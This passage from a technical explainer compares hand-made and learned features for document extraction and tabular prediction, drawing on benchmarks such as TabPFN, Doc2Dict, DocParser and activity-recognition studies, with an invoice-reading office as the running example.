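More data can also improve a system without learned features. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research trained four simple learning methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". They used up to a billion words of text, when most researchers were using a million or fewer. Nobody had to label the examples by hand, because in well-edited text the word on the page is the right answer.

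Each tenfold increase in the amount of text raised accuracy by a roughly similar amount, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their effort between improving algorithms and collecting text. Most of the methods in the study, which people often cite in support of neural networks, used a standard set of hand-made features based on nearby words. The study is therefore evidence that learned weights benefit from more data, but it doesn't show whether learned features are better.

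The accounts office can draw the same kind of curve for its own invoices. Suppose it trains both kinds of system on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labelled invoices and gets these F1 scores on a separate test set:

| Training invoices | Hand-made features | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The network gains four points each time the number of labeled invoices doubles, while the hand-made features gain one. At those rates, the network would overtake at about 5,000 invoices. Curves usually flatten as they approach the best possible score, so this estimate is probably optimistic, and the office should check it at 4,000. If each label takes a clerk three minutes, going from 2,000 to 5,000 invoices would take 150 hours. The office can avoid this work if it can use amounts its staff have already typed in.

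### Tables, where people have already chosen the features

Tables are a good test of learned features because each column, such as a customer's age or number of late payments, is already a quantity somebody chose to record. For years, gradient-boosted trees were the usual choice for predicting an outcome from a table. These are a sequence of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

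Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared trees with networks in 2022, mostly on tables with about 10,000 training rows. The trees were more accurate, even after the networks were tuned at length. One of their experiments suggests why. They replaced the columns with random mixtures of all the columns, which preserves the information but destroys the individual features. A standard network's accuracy hardly changed, while the trees became less accurate than the network. A tree tests one column at a time, so it benefits from columns that people chose well. A standard network has to learn from the data that individual columns are meaningful. Useless columns also reduced the networks' accuracy more, and the networks were worse at fitting abrupt changes in the answer, such as a fee that applies above a threshold.

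In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) later judged that only 12 of the 47 datasets in that study met their standards for realistic prediction tasks. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, each with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. Boosted trees still came first with ordinary tuning, but networks moved slightly ahead when the researchers combined several tuned versions of each model. So networks trained from scratch had roughly caught up, though they needed a great deal of tuning to do so.

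Pretraining changed the results much more. In *Nature* in 2025, Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues described a new version of TabPFN, a network that does nearly all its learning before it receives the user's table. Its developers trained it on artificial tables, around 100 million of them according to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, an online guide to benchmarks. The user gives it the labelled rows and the new rows together, and it predicts the new rows' labels without changing its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it beat all the other methods in the *Nature* study, taking 2.8 seconds compared with four hours of tuning for the others. Erickson and colleagues also found it well ahead on the 33 of their datasets within those limits.

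*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, gives more recent results on the same 51 datasets. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model that leads another by 400 points has expected odds of ten to one of doing better on a given task. Scores are comparable within a column. "Tuned" models here also combine several versions.

| Model | All 51 datasets | 36 with up to 10,000 training rows | 15 with 10,000 to 100,000 |
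|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, pretrained | 1866 | 1796 | 2293 |
| RealMLP, a network trained from scratch, tuned | 1474 | 1455 | 1608 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees, tuned | 1404 | 1372 | 1572 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees, tuned | 1394 | 1349 | 1600 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1355 | 1305 | 1572 |
| RealMLP, default settings | 1217 | 1212 | 1264 |

The results give little support to learned features without pretraining. After tuning, RealMLP was somewhat ahead of the trees, but on the larger tables the difference was well within the margin of error. With default settings, RealMLP was far behind CatBoost. The pretrained model was almost 400 points ahead of the tuned RealMLP. It also trained in about two seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with about 50 minutes for RealMLP.

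TabPFN and RealMLP also differ in architecture, so we can't credit the whole gap to pretraining. Elo also counts wins regardless of their size. The report also gives the average drop in error from replacing a model with the best one for each dataset, which is 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for the tuned LightGBM. This difference is useful but less dramatic than the ratings make it look.

Prior Labs has an obvious interest in these figures, and several of the benchmark's maintainers work there. However, Google's TabFM and another developer's EXAONE-Tabular also beat every tree model in the comparison by more than 300 points. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) also report in *TabICLv2* that pretrained models have overtaken boosted trees on benchmarks. Two of the three researchers who documented the trees' lead in 2022 have since helped to end it, Varoquaux as an author of *TabICLv2* and Grinsztajn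 as a developer of TabPFN.

No specialist added new columns to the data in these tests. Erickson and colleagues used the datasets as they found them and note that further feature engineering could improve the results and change the ranking.

### When the data come from somewhere else

Pretraining still requires data, but developers supply most of it once, from outside the user's task, and each user benefits if those data resemble the user's task. In Damian and colleagues' theory, resemblance means precisely that both tasks depend on the same directions. Nobody can check this directly for real tasks, but the failures of pretrained models offer some clues.

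Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, looked for such failures in 142 datasets with about 100 to a million training rows. Pretrained models were clearly the best on half the datasets and matched the best conventional model on another fifth. They did worse on tables with over 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the test rows come from hospitals, customers or other groups absent from the training data. Testing an invoice reader on new suppliers poses a similar problem. After accounting for these two properties, Purucker and colleagues found no significant effect from others that had seemed to matter, such as having many columns.

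The two failures probably have different causes. A large table may contain enough examples for a model trained from scratch to learn what it needs, which makes pretraining less valuable. It may also be larger than any table in the pretraining data. Grouped tables can be small, so the more likely problem with them is that the artificial tables included too few grouped ones.

Prior Labs acted on that second possibility when it developed TabPFN-3.5. It changed the program that generates the artificial tables to produce more realistic grouped data, more columns and columns with many categories. The new model improved on its predecessor in all these areas. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best conventional models, though tuned networks stayed ahead on larger tables. We would expect these gains if resemblance matters, but they could also have come from other changes. Prior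 Labs doubled the network's width and changed how it represents each cell. In some of the grouped tests, it also gave the model a column identifying the group, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes.

Text can supply useful knowledge about a table too. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate the weights of a version 2 system before fitting it to any data. For each column, they gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the column's effect on the outcome and measured how much more likely "positive" was than "negative" as the next word. They averaged the results over different phrasings to estimate the column's weight, and treated the estimate as less certain if the results differed between phrasings. They then used Bayesian regression to combine these estimates with the training data, which could shift an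 uncertain estimate more easily than a confident one.

The method improved predictions on 13 of 15 tables from which part of the training data, such as certain age groups, had been removed to make it unrepresentative. On average it recovered 42% of the lost performance. One table held records of 508 cancer patients that had never been public, so the language model can't have memorised it. Here people chose the features, and pretraining helped only with the weights. The method also needs meaningful column names, since a language model can't infer anything from a name like "x17".

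For invoices, the relevant pretraining data are pages and text. Gómez and Sánchez's language models needed only three worked examples to read synthetic electricity bills well, so they had already learned the rest of what they needed from other data. The accounts office can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data to see whether they include invoices like its own. It has to judge the resemblance by testing the model on its invoices, which takes far fewer labels than training a network. If a model reads 90% of 200 randomly chosen invoices correctly, its true accuracy on the office's invoices is probably within about four percentage points of 90%.

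The office should also check which documents the model misreads. If the model reads most invoices well but fails on handwritten delivery notes, its pretraining may have included too few of them. The office can then spend its labelling budget on delivery notes alone, or write rules for them if their format is fixed.

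## Deciding how much of the pipeline to train end to end

An office with enough invoices to train a network, or with a pretrained model that suits them, still has to decide how much of the work the network should do. It could keep a separate OCR engine and train only the later steps, or use a single network that extracts the amount directly from the scan. The usual argument for the single network is that a pipeline loses information between stages and its errors add up.

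### What a best guess throws away

Suppose the tool supplier's invoice quotes the customer's order number, 5-4471, and the 5 is smudged. An S would be 1.5 times as likely as a 5 to leave this mark, so the OCR engine outputs "S-4471". The next stage has information the engine lacks, which is that 19 out of 20 order numbers starting with 5 or S start with 5. If it also received the factor of 1.5, it could calculate that the odds in favour of a 5 are 19/1.5, or about 13 to 1.

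But it receives only the letter S. Suppose the engine normally reads 99% of S's correctly and mistakes 1% of 5's for an S. The odds in favour of a 5 are then 19 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.19 to 1, so the stage keeps the S and gets the order number wrong. The engine outputs the same letter for a doubtful S as for a perfect one, so no later stage can distinguish them.

The general result is the data processing inequality: processing a signal can't add information about its source. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) gives a version for classifiers. If φ is any processing of an image, then

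(lowest achievable error from the image) ≤ (lowest achievable error from φ of the image).

The two sides are equal if φ discards only things that don't affect the answer, such as dust on the scanner glass.

The inequality compares the best possible classifiers, which nobody has in practice. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman (2025) studied a classifier that approaches the best possible one as its training set grows, and proved that for any finite number of training examples, some processing of the input beforehand improves its accuracy. The proof doesn't show that OCR is such a step, but it plausibly is for an office with 2,000 invoices, because without OCR a network would have to learn to read from those invoices.

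### How errors accumulate

If three independent stages are each right 95% of the time, all three are right about 86% of the time (0.95³). With ten such stages, the figure is 60%. For all three stages to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right 98.3% of the time.

Dropping the assumption of independence changes the result only moderately. If the three stages always failed on the same bad scans, the pipeline would be right 95% of the time, and in the worst case 85%. A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes any mistake makes the final answer wrong. An OCR error in the supplier's slogan doesn't affect the amount, and a check on the arithmetic can correct a misread digit. A single network also has to find, read and interpret the amount, and it can fail at any of these. Joint training helps if it teaches the later steps to allow for the mistakes of the earlier ones.

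Pipelines also take more upkeep. In *End-to-end information extraction in handwritten documents* (2024), a study of marriage records from Paris, Constum, Preel and colleagues point out that each stage of a pipeline needs its own labelled data, and that changing one stage may mean retraining the later ones. They still call the choice between integrated and sequential systems "an open debate", and cite a pipeline with a pretrained language model that beat an integrated system.

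### Passing on the alternatives

One defense of pipelines is that the OCR engine doesn't have to output a single reading. It could output "S, 60%; 5, 40%" and leave the choice to the next stage. Many OCR engines calculate such probabilities internally but output only the most likely string.

*Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) measured how much a search of scanned documents misses when the database keeps only the most likely string for each line. Recall on simple queries could be as low as 0.3. In the paper's example, a search for "Ford" misses an insurance claim because the most likely string doesn't contain that word. One remedy is to store the k most likely strings for each line. But a line with ten doubtful characters, each with two possible readings, has 1,024 possible strings, so a short list may still leave out the right one. The other remedy is to store a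 graph in which every path spells one possible string and every step has a probability. The graph keeps all the strings, but searching it is slower and more complicated.

Both remedies recover only part of the loss. The engine can't pass on a reading it never generated, and a list of characters leaves out stamps, ruled lines and bold type. But neither remedy needs end-to-end training, and a hand-written rule can search the alternatives as well as a network can. The data processing inequality is therefore a reason to pass on more information, and end-to-end training is only one way to do that.

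### Labels that the office already has

A second advantage of end-to-end training, easier to measure in money, is that it can learn from the answers an accounts office has already recorded. A system that classifies words also needs labels showing which words on the page are the answer. A program can create these labels by searching the page for the recorded value, as CloudScan's did, but it often misses the right words or labels the wrong ones. *Doc2Dict* (Townsend, Ito-Fisher and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on 100 non-disclosure agreements, with a search that tolerated differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals. For the agreement's effective date, the search found 60% of the right passages, and 58% of its matches were right. For the names of the parties, only 42% of its matches were right.

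The Attend, Copy, Parse network of Palm and colleagues learns from the recorded value without these labels. It stores every run of up to four words at its position on the page. The "attend" step gives each run i a score uᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

The "copy" step uses these weights to average the characters of all the runs, and the "parse" step rewrites the result in the required format, for example changing "1,048.00" to "1048". Training compares the final characters with the recorded ones.

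Suppose early in training the network gives 1,248.00 a weight of 0.6 and 1,048.00 a weight of 0.4. The two strings differ only in their third character, so the copied version of that character is 60% "2" and 40% "0". The recorded answer has a 0 there. If we ignore the parse step, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Its slope is −0.6 with respect to the score for 1,048.00 and +0.6 with respect to the score for 1,248.00. Gradient descent therefore raises the right amount's score and lowers the wrong one's, although nobody has marked either on the page. Since the scores depend on the surrounding words and layout, the correction carries over to other invoices. If the payment slip repeats 1,048.00, the network can copy it from either place and still be right.

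Palm and colleagues tested the network on 28,912 invoices from 860 suppliers that were not in the training data. The production system in the table classifies words using hand-made features. The last column is the share of recorded values that a search could find in the OCR text, a rough ceiling for any system that copies from that text.

| Field | Production system | Same, without its sum check | Attend, Copy, Parse | Value found in text |
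|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Order number | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Date | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Subtotal | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Tax | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tax rate | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The network was slightly better on average but worse on the three amounts that the sum check covers. It beat the rough ceiling on the tax rate because it had learned to output a zero when an invoice printed no tax. The network can't train with the sum check itself because gradient descent needs differentiable steps. Palm and colleagues designed a differentiable version, but it didn't improve the results.

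The two systems also differ in their features, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of end-to-end training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) make a cleaner comparison in *Tag, Copy or Predict*. They trained the same network in two ways on photographs of Chinese business licences, using the same OCR engine both times. The network scored an F1 of 82.15 when its labels came from a rule-based search, and 84.37 when it learned the answers' locations from the recorded values alone. Training the later steps together therefore gained about two points on one set of 468 test photographs.

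### Doc2Dict against a pipeline

Doc2Dict starts from T5, a pretrained language model, and learns to generate the finished database record from a document's text. Townsend and colleagues compared it with pipelines that search the text for the recorded values, train a model to tag the matching words, and apply rules to select and reformat the tagged values.

| Documents | Doc2Dict, F1 | Pipeline, F1 | Average length of test documents (tokens) |
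|---|---|---|---|
| DeepForm: political advertising disclosures | 0.900 | 0.761 | 3,676 |
| Kleister-NDA: non-disclosure agreements | 0.809 | 0.777 | 3,802 |
| Kleister-Charity: charity reports | 0.561 | 0.801 | 14,272 |

Two fields, a charity's income and its spending, account for over half of the gap between Doc2Dict and the pipeline on charity reports. Doc2Dict scored 0.168 on income, against 0.709 for the pipeline, and 0.124 on spending, against 0.685. On the other six fields, Doc2Dict averaged 0.71 and the pipeline 0.83.

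Townsend and colleagues suspect that the length of the reports is the cause. Doc2Dict splits a document into chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and encodes each chunk separately. Income and spending usually appear in tables, so a figure can end up in a different chunk from its heading. About 6.5% of the reports were longer than the model's limit of roughly 32,000 tokens, so the model never received the end of them.

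Another experiment in the paper suggests that the way T5 tokenizes numbers is a further cause. T5 splits "1048" and "1,048.00" into different tokens, so it can't just copy the digits from one format to the other. After 50,000 training examples, it still reformatted about 5% of numbers incorrectly. When the team made each digit a separate token, the task became trivial. Tokenization may also explain why Doc2Dict won overall on DeepForm but lost on the gross amount, the field an accounts office would care about most, by 0.853 to 0.98.

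These faults come from one network's design, and a better design might remove them. Another result in the paper is better evidence about end-to-end training itself. On two tasks with reliable word-level labels and no reformatting, a conventional tagging model beat Doc2Dict, by 0.896 to 0.865 on names in text and by 0.987 to 0.959 on short spoken queries. So training on final answers has an advantage here when the alternative is poor labels from a search, but not when good labels exist.

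### DocParser and the value of learning to read

In *DocParser*, Dhouib, Bettaieb and Shabou (2023) compared a network that reads fields directly from the image with LayoutLM-v3, a pretrained model that needs OCR text. For the insurance statements, they used an OCR engine they had trained further on the same documents, so the comparison was fair to the OCR pipeline.

| System | SROIE receipts, F1 | CORD receipts, F1 | Insurance statements, F1 |
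|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM-v3 with OCR | 77.7 | 80.2 | 90.8 |
| DocParser without practice in reading pages | 77.5 | 75.0 | 89.7 |
| DocParser with practice, shorter pretraining | 84.9 | 84.2 | 95.9 |
| DocParser, full pretraining | 87.3 | 84.5 | 96.2 |

The difference matters more if a clerk has to handle every document that contains a mistake. DocParser got every field right on 77.5% of the insurance statements, and LayoutLM-v3 on 58.1%. DocParser was also faster on an ordinary processor, taking 4.4 seconds a page compared with 7.7 for LayoutLM-v3 including OCR.

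The second row shows that without pretraining on whole-page transcription, the end-to-end network did no better than the pipeline on any of the three sets. The result therefore supports end-to-end reading combined with pretraining, but not end-to-end training alone.

DocParser's training also relied heavily on OCR. In the first phase of pretraining, part of the network learned to imitate the internal features of an existing OCR engine. In the second, it learned to transcribe 1.5 million pages, using transcriptions produced by Donut, which had learned from the output of a commercial OCR engine. Such systems are called "OCR-free" and run without a separate OCR engine, but their builders used one to train them.

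### How many examples the final answer alone requires

Learning from final answers can take more examples, because each one reveals less about the steps in between. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) studied a learner that has to discover an unknown step from examples in which the step runs T times in a row. They proved that if the examples include every intermediate result, the number required doesn't grow with T. If they include only the final result, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the kind of step.

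*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes a worst case in which a learner that sees only final answers needs at least about dT/ε examples, where d measures how many different steps are possible, T is the number of steps in the process, and ε is the target error rate. A ten-step process could then need ten times as many examples as a single step. Even with enough examples, learning from final answers alone can be computationally intractable when learning from the intermediate steps would be easy.

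The opposite can also happen. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where the single step is hard to learn but the final answer is always the same, so the learner needs no examples to predict it. An invoice reader has a similar but smaller advantage, because it can find the amount without reading the slogan correctly.

These are worst-case results about repeating one step, so the office can't use them to work out how many invoices it needs. They do describe the trade-off between a few invoices on which someone has marked the answers and many for which the office has only the typed amounts.

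Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, made a different argument about systems that must almost never fail, such as self-driving cars. If a system fails once in a million cases, it takes around a million test cases just to see one failure. But if an accident requires three safeguards to fail at once, and they fail nearly independently, engineers can test each one separately and multiply the failure rates. In the paper's example, three failure rates of about one in a million, with a small allowance for dependence, give a joint rate of about 10⁻¹⁸.

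Multiplying failure rates this way doesn't help an ordinary pipeline, where one failed stage can spoil the answer. If three successive stages each fail 5% of the time, the answer is wrong up to 14% of the time. Three independent safeguards with the same failure rate all fail together only once in 8,000 cases. The argument therefore supports separate checks, which the office can also put around an end-to-end reader. It depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently, which is hard to verify for rare failures, and something like a torn page could defeat all three.

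### When the parts fail to train together

Even with enough examples, a network can also fail to learn if training on the final answer gives no useful signal for improving its parts. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) demonstrated this with small images of a single line that slopes up or down. The network received k images at once and had to determine whether the number of downward slopes was even or odd. When the researchers also trained the first part of the network on the slope of each image, the network soon solved the task for every k they tried. When they trained it only on the even-or-odd answer, it learned the task for one or two images but made no progress for three or more, even with eight times as many training steps.

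With three images, knowing that the count is even says nothing about any one slope unless the network already knows the other two. At the start of training it knows none of them, so the gradient contains almost no useful information. For an idealised version of the task with d pixels per image, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the useful part of the gradient shrinks at least as fast as

(√(k log d / d))ᵏ,

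ignoring constants. With 784 pixels, this is about 0.09 for one image, 0.004 for three and 0.001 for four.

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found a similar failure on an even simpler task. Each module received one of ten symbols, passed it through a layer of only four units, and had to reproduce it. One module learned this easily. Each extra module in the chain multiplied the training time by about ten. Eight of ten runs with five modules had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. Glasmachers then attached these modules to a digit reader that was about 99.3% accurate by itself. With one module attached, accuracy was still nearly 99%. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four the network learned nothing.

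A third experiment trained a system with two parts that depended on each other. One predicted how a robot would move on a board, and the other used those predictions to plan five moves. Training both together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs, while training the predictor first and then the planner worked reliably.

Glasmachers calls these examples "somewhat contrived", and they are far from reading invoices. His chains lacked the shortcut connections that help signals pass through modern deep networks. A recorded amount is also a much more informative target than an even-or-odd answer, which is about the least informative possible. In the example with 1,248.00 and 1,048.00, one wrong digit was enough to push the attention towards the right line. The office would be closer to the hard case if it had recorded only whether it paid or queried each invoice.

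Successful systems for documents mostly avoid the problem by training in stages. Palm and colleagues first trained the parser for amounts separately, on examples produced by text patterns. Constum and colleagues found that starting from a network trained on another collection didn't work for the marriage records. They had to train theirs on artificial pages, starting with single lines, then moving to full pages, and only then to extracting information. Such systems are more accurately described as trained in parts and then adjusted together, though people often call them end-to-end.

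### Models that read the page directly

The office can now rent a vision-language model, which takes an image and an instruction and writes text. The developer has already done the staged training, so the office only has to decide whether to send the model the scan itself or first extract the text with a separate program and send that.

Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, tried both with eight models. For the text version they used Docling, an open-source program that recognises the text and layout and writes them in simple markup. The table gives the percentage of fields that four of the models got right, with the image score first and the text score second.

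| Model | Scanned invoices | Clean synthetic invoices | Scanned receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7 / 63.9 | 96.5 / 85.1 | 87.5 / 46.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.0 / 64.0 | 96.0 / 84.9 | 69.2 / 42.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.1 / 61.2 | 84.7 / 84.9 | 66.9 / 41.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.0 / 55.4 | 45.7 / 84.6 | 53.8 / 36.7 |

The clean invoices illustrate both sides of the argument about lost information. All eight models, from the smallest to the most capable, scored between 84.1% and 85.5% when given the text. Docling had apparently lost or garbled what they needed to get the rest right, and a better model couldn't restore it. But the smallest model did far better with the text than with the image, as Turgeman's result would lead us to expect, because it read images too poorly to benefit from the extra information in them.

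The large gaps on scans partly reflect Docling's performance, since Shen and colleagues found much smaller gaps between images and OCR text, and one of the models they tested did better with the text. Berghaus and colleagues also used public documents, which the models may have seen in training. The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of input, as it did in the benchmark by Ji and colleagues.

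### Text that is not on the page

A model that writes its answer can produce text that isn't in the document. It chooses each token according to its probability given the page and the tokens already written. When a smudge or a missing field makes the evidence on the page weak, the result depends mainly on what usually comes next in the training data. Townsend and colleagues found that Doc2Dict extended the town name "Sutton" to "Sutton-upon-Thames". In another case, it produced "basic income annually in british pounds" instead of a charity's name beginning with "Basic Income", apparently switching to the description of a different field.

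Training can encourage a network to fill in unreadable text from context. While teaching DocParser to transcribe pages, Dhouib and colleagues hid about 15% of each image and trained it to predict the hidden text from what surrounded it. This raised F1 by between 0.2 and 0.5 points on all three test sets. The skill is useful when a crease runs through a familiar word, but it is dangerous when the crease runs through an amount, because the network could fill in the wrong number.

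Letting a network write new text can raise or lower its accuracy. The network of Wang and colleagues has one mode that can only select tokens from the OCR output and another that can also write its own. On the business licences, allowing the network to write raised F1 from 84.37 to 89.08, because it could correct OCR errors. On EPHOIE, another set of Chinese documents, writing lowered F1 from 86.19 to 84.67 and was about twenty times slower. The researchers attribute the lower score to the great variety of Chinese characters in that set and too little text to learn them from.

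When a hand-written rule finds no match, it leaves the field empty, which a program can easily detect, but a believable made-up value needs a different check. The table lists four wrong answers for the tool supplier's invoice, where the amount due is 1,048.00.

| Answer | Cause | Check that catches it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount: nothing | A rule didn't find "TOTAL DUE" | Send empty fields to a clerk | None needed |
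| Amount: 1,084.00 | A model swapped two digits | Search for the amount in separate OCR text | Is it formatted as an amount? |
| Amount: 1,248.00 | A rule or model ignored the deposit | Subtract the deposit from the total | Search for the amount; add subtotal and VAT |
| Order number: 5-4417, on an invoice that prints none | A model filled in a likely value | Search for the number in separate OCR text | Is it formatted as an order number? |

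The figures for these calculations should come from a separate OCR engine. A model that writes the subtotal, tax and total itself has learned from many invoices where they add up, so it could produce three wrong numbers that also add up.

Searching for the answer in OCR text has a drawback too. With 2% of characters misread, an exact search would send about 15% of correct amounts to a clerk. Accepting one wrong character would reduce these false alarms but also let through most single-digit errors, which are what the office wants to catch. It is safer to use the alternatives that the OCR engine normally discards. The program could then accept 1,048.00 if the engine ranked 1,043.00 first but also gave the 8 a high probability. This would still miss an error if a smudge caused both the engine and the model to make the same mistake.

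## Testing both on data from another source

A system that reads the accounts office's invoices well may do badly when the invoices change. Suppose the company buys a business in Germany, whose invoices come from different suppliers, pass through a different scanner and follow different conventions. People who favour learning often say that hand-built rules fail after such a change. The tests on unseen invoice layouts involved a milder change, because little differed apart from the supplier.

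### Why either kind of system can fail

The criticism of rules is plausible because people tune rules on the data they have. Someone who has read 200 British invoices may write a pattern that matches amounts with a point before the last two digits. The pattern works on all 200, so its writer has no reason to suspect that the format is a local convention. A German invoice would print 1,048.00 as 1.048,00, which the pattern doesn't match.

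The same criticism applies to learned features, because a network can learn a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in data from elsewhere. *Investigating Domain-agnostic Performance in Activity Recognition using Accelerometer Data* (Hasthanasombat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example. If everyone recorded walking were elderly and everyone recorded running were young, a network could score well by recognising age, but it would make mistakes on young walkers.

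In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found signs of a real shortcut. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one hospital and only about 1% of those from the other. They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the X-rays only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.86. The network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.82 on X-rays from a third. A separate test showed that a network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, although this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so.

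Hand-made features offer some protection, because a person is unlikely to propose "which hospital" as a sign of pneumonia. The protection is incomplete if a program then learns the weights. If one hospital's machine produces darker images, training will give a large weight to a seemingly harmless feature such as average brightness.

### A fair test

A cross-dataset test uses data that other people, devices or organisations collected. To compare the two approaches fairly, the office would give the rule writer and the network the same invoices, then freeze both systems before testing them on invoices from a source that neither side has used. Nobody could add a keyword, adjust a threshold, retrain a weight or choose between versions after looking at the new source.

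The results should include both the score on the new data and the drop from the score on familiar data, because either can mislead on its own. A system that drops from 95% to 80% has lost more than one that drops from 70% to 65%, but it is still the better choice.

With several sources, the office can repeat the test, leaving out a different source each time. Hasthanasombat and colleagues call this leave-datasets-out testing. The number of sources matters more than the number of documents. Ten thousand invoices from one German company give a precise measure of accuracy at that company, but they test transfer to a new source only once.

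It can be hard to establish that a pretrained model has never seen a data source. *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (2026) points out this difficulty with public sensor datasets, which may have been available during pretraining. Prior exposure helps people too. A programmer who has handled German invoices will allow for the decimal comma without needing an example.

Research on encrypted internet traffic shows how much the choice of test matters. In *One Task to Rule Them All*, Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three published neural networks, which identify websites or services from traffic patterns, on one another's datasets. The methods performed comparably, except that each did unusually well on the dataset from its own paper. The team then trained up to 19 classifiers on traffic from one real network and tested them on traffic from another. The best scored between 30% and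 40%, and a program that looked up the most similar training example was not far behind. The best models also differed less from one another than repeated training runs of the same model did.

### Activity recognition from motion sensors

The most direct comparison of hand-made and learned features comes from research on phones and wearable sensors. In *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization in Human Activity Recognition*, Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022) combined five public datasets, each with 9 to 19 people. The sensors were accelerometers, worn in places such as the wrist, chest, ankle or pocket. The team converted the recordings to the same sampling rate and the same five labels (walking, running, sitting, standing and stairs), then cut them into 43,511 five-second windows.

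For the hand-made version, the team used the TSFEL software library to compute 192 features of each window, including summaries of its frequencies. They fed these to logistic regression (the weighted sum of version 2) or to a small network with one hidden layer. Three convolutional networks learned their own features from the signals. In a hybrid version, each of these networks also received the 192 hand-made features.

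The easiest test used random windows from the same datasets as the training data. The other three used new people from a dataset used in training, a new dataset after training on the other four, and a new dataset after training on just one. The table gives average F1 as a percentage.

| System | Familiar data | New people | New dataset, trained on four | New dataset, trained on one | Average of the three unfamiliar tests |
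|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features, logistic regression | 90.5 | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
| Hand-made features, small network | 92.9 | 87.1 | 70.1 | 51.5 | 69.6 |
| Base convolutional network | 92.1 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| Base network with hand-made features added | 93.5 | 85.3 | 67.7 | 47.8 | 67.0 |

The base network beat logistic regression by 1.6 points on familiar data but lost by 4.7 on unfamiliar data. Its score dropped 26.8 points between the two, compared with 20.5 for logistic regression. Even the win on familiar data is doubtful evidence for learned features, because the small network with hand-made features did slightly better there than all three convolutional networks. The hybrid was the best of the four on familiar data, but it did worse than the hand-made features alone on every unfamiliar test. Adding learned features therefore seems to have made the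 system depend more on peculiarities of the training data.

All the systems learned their weights, so the study supports hand-made features but doesn't test rules. The networks had no pretraining, and the datasets were small. Bento and colleagues averaged each system's results over nine combinations of training settings instead of tuning each system separately. This probably hurt the networks more, since their results varied more between settings. The gap of about three points after training on a single dataset is no larger than the variation between datasets, and there were only five datasets.

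The networks also received some help from a hand-made feature. An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and the three values change if the wearer turns the device around. Their combined magnitude,

m = √(x² + y² + z²),

does not. Bento and colleagues gave it to every network as a fourth signal because it should be more stable across datasets.

Hasthanasombat and colleagues reached a similar result on a narrower task, distinguishing walking from climbing stairs with a sensor on the right wrist. They reasoned that people repeat these movements at most a few times a second, so they gave a small network only the strength of the low frequencies. Over all nine combinations of three training and three test datasets, this method was significantly more accurate than one of two leading deep networks and about as accurate as the other. It also trained at least ten times faster.

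### Can regularisation close the gap?

One possible explanation is that the convolutional networks fitted their training data too closely. Regularisation is a general name for methods that discourage this. Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Regularization Methods for Domain Generalization in Accelerometer-Based Human Activity Recognition*, tried six of them on the same data. The most successful, Mixup, creates artificial training examples by blending two real ones, i and j:

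x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

If λ is 0.8 and the two examples are walking and running, the network should assign 80% to walking and 20% to running. This encourages its output to change gradually between examples.

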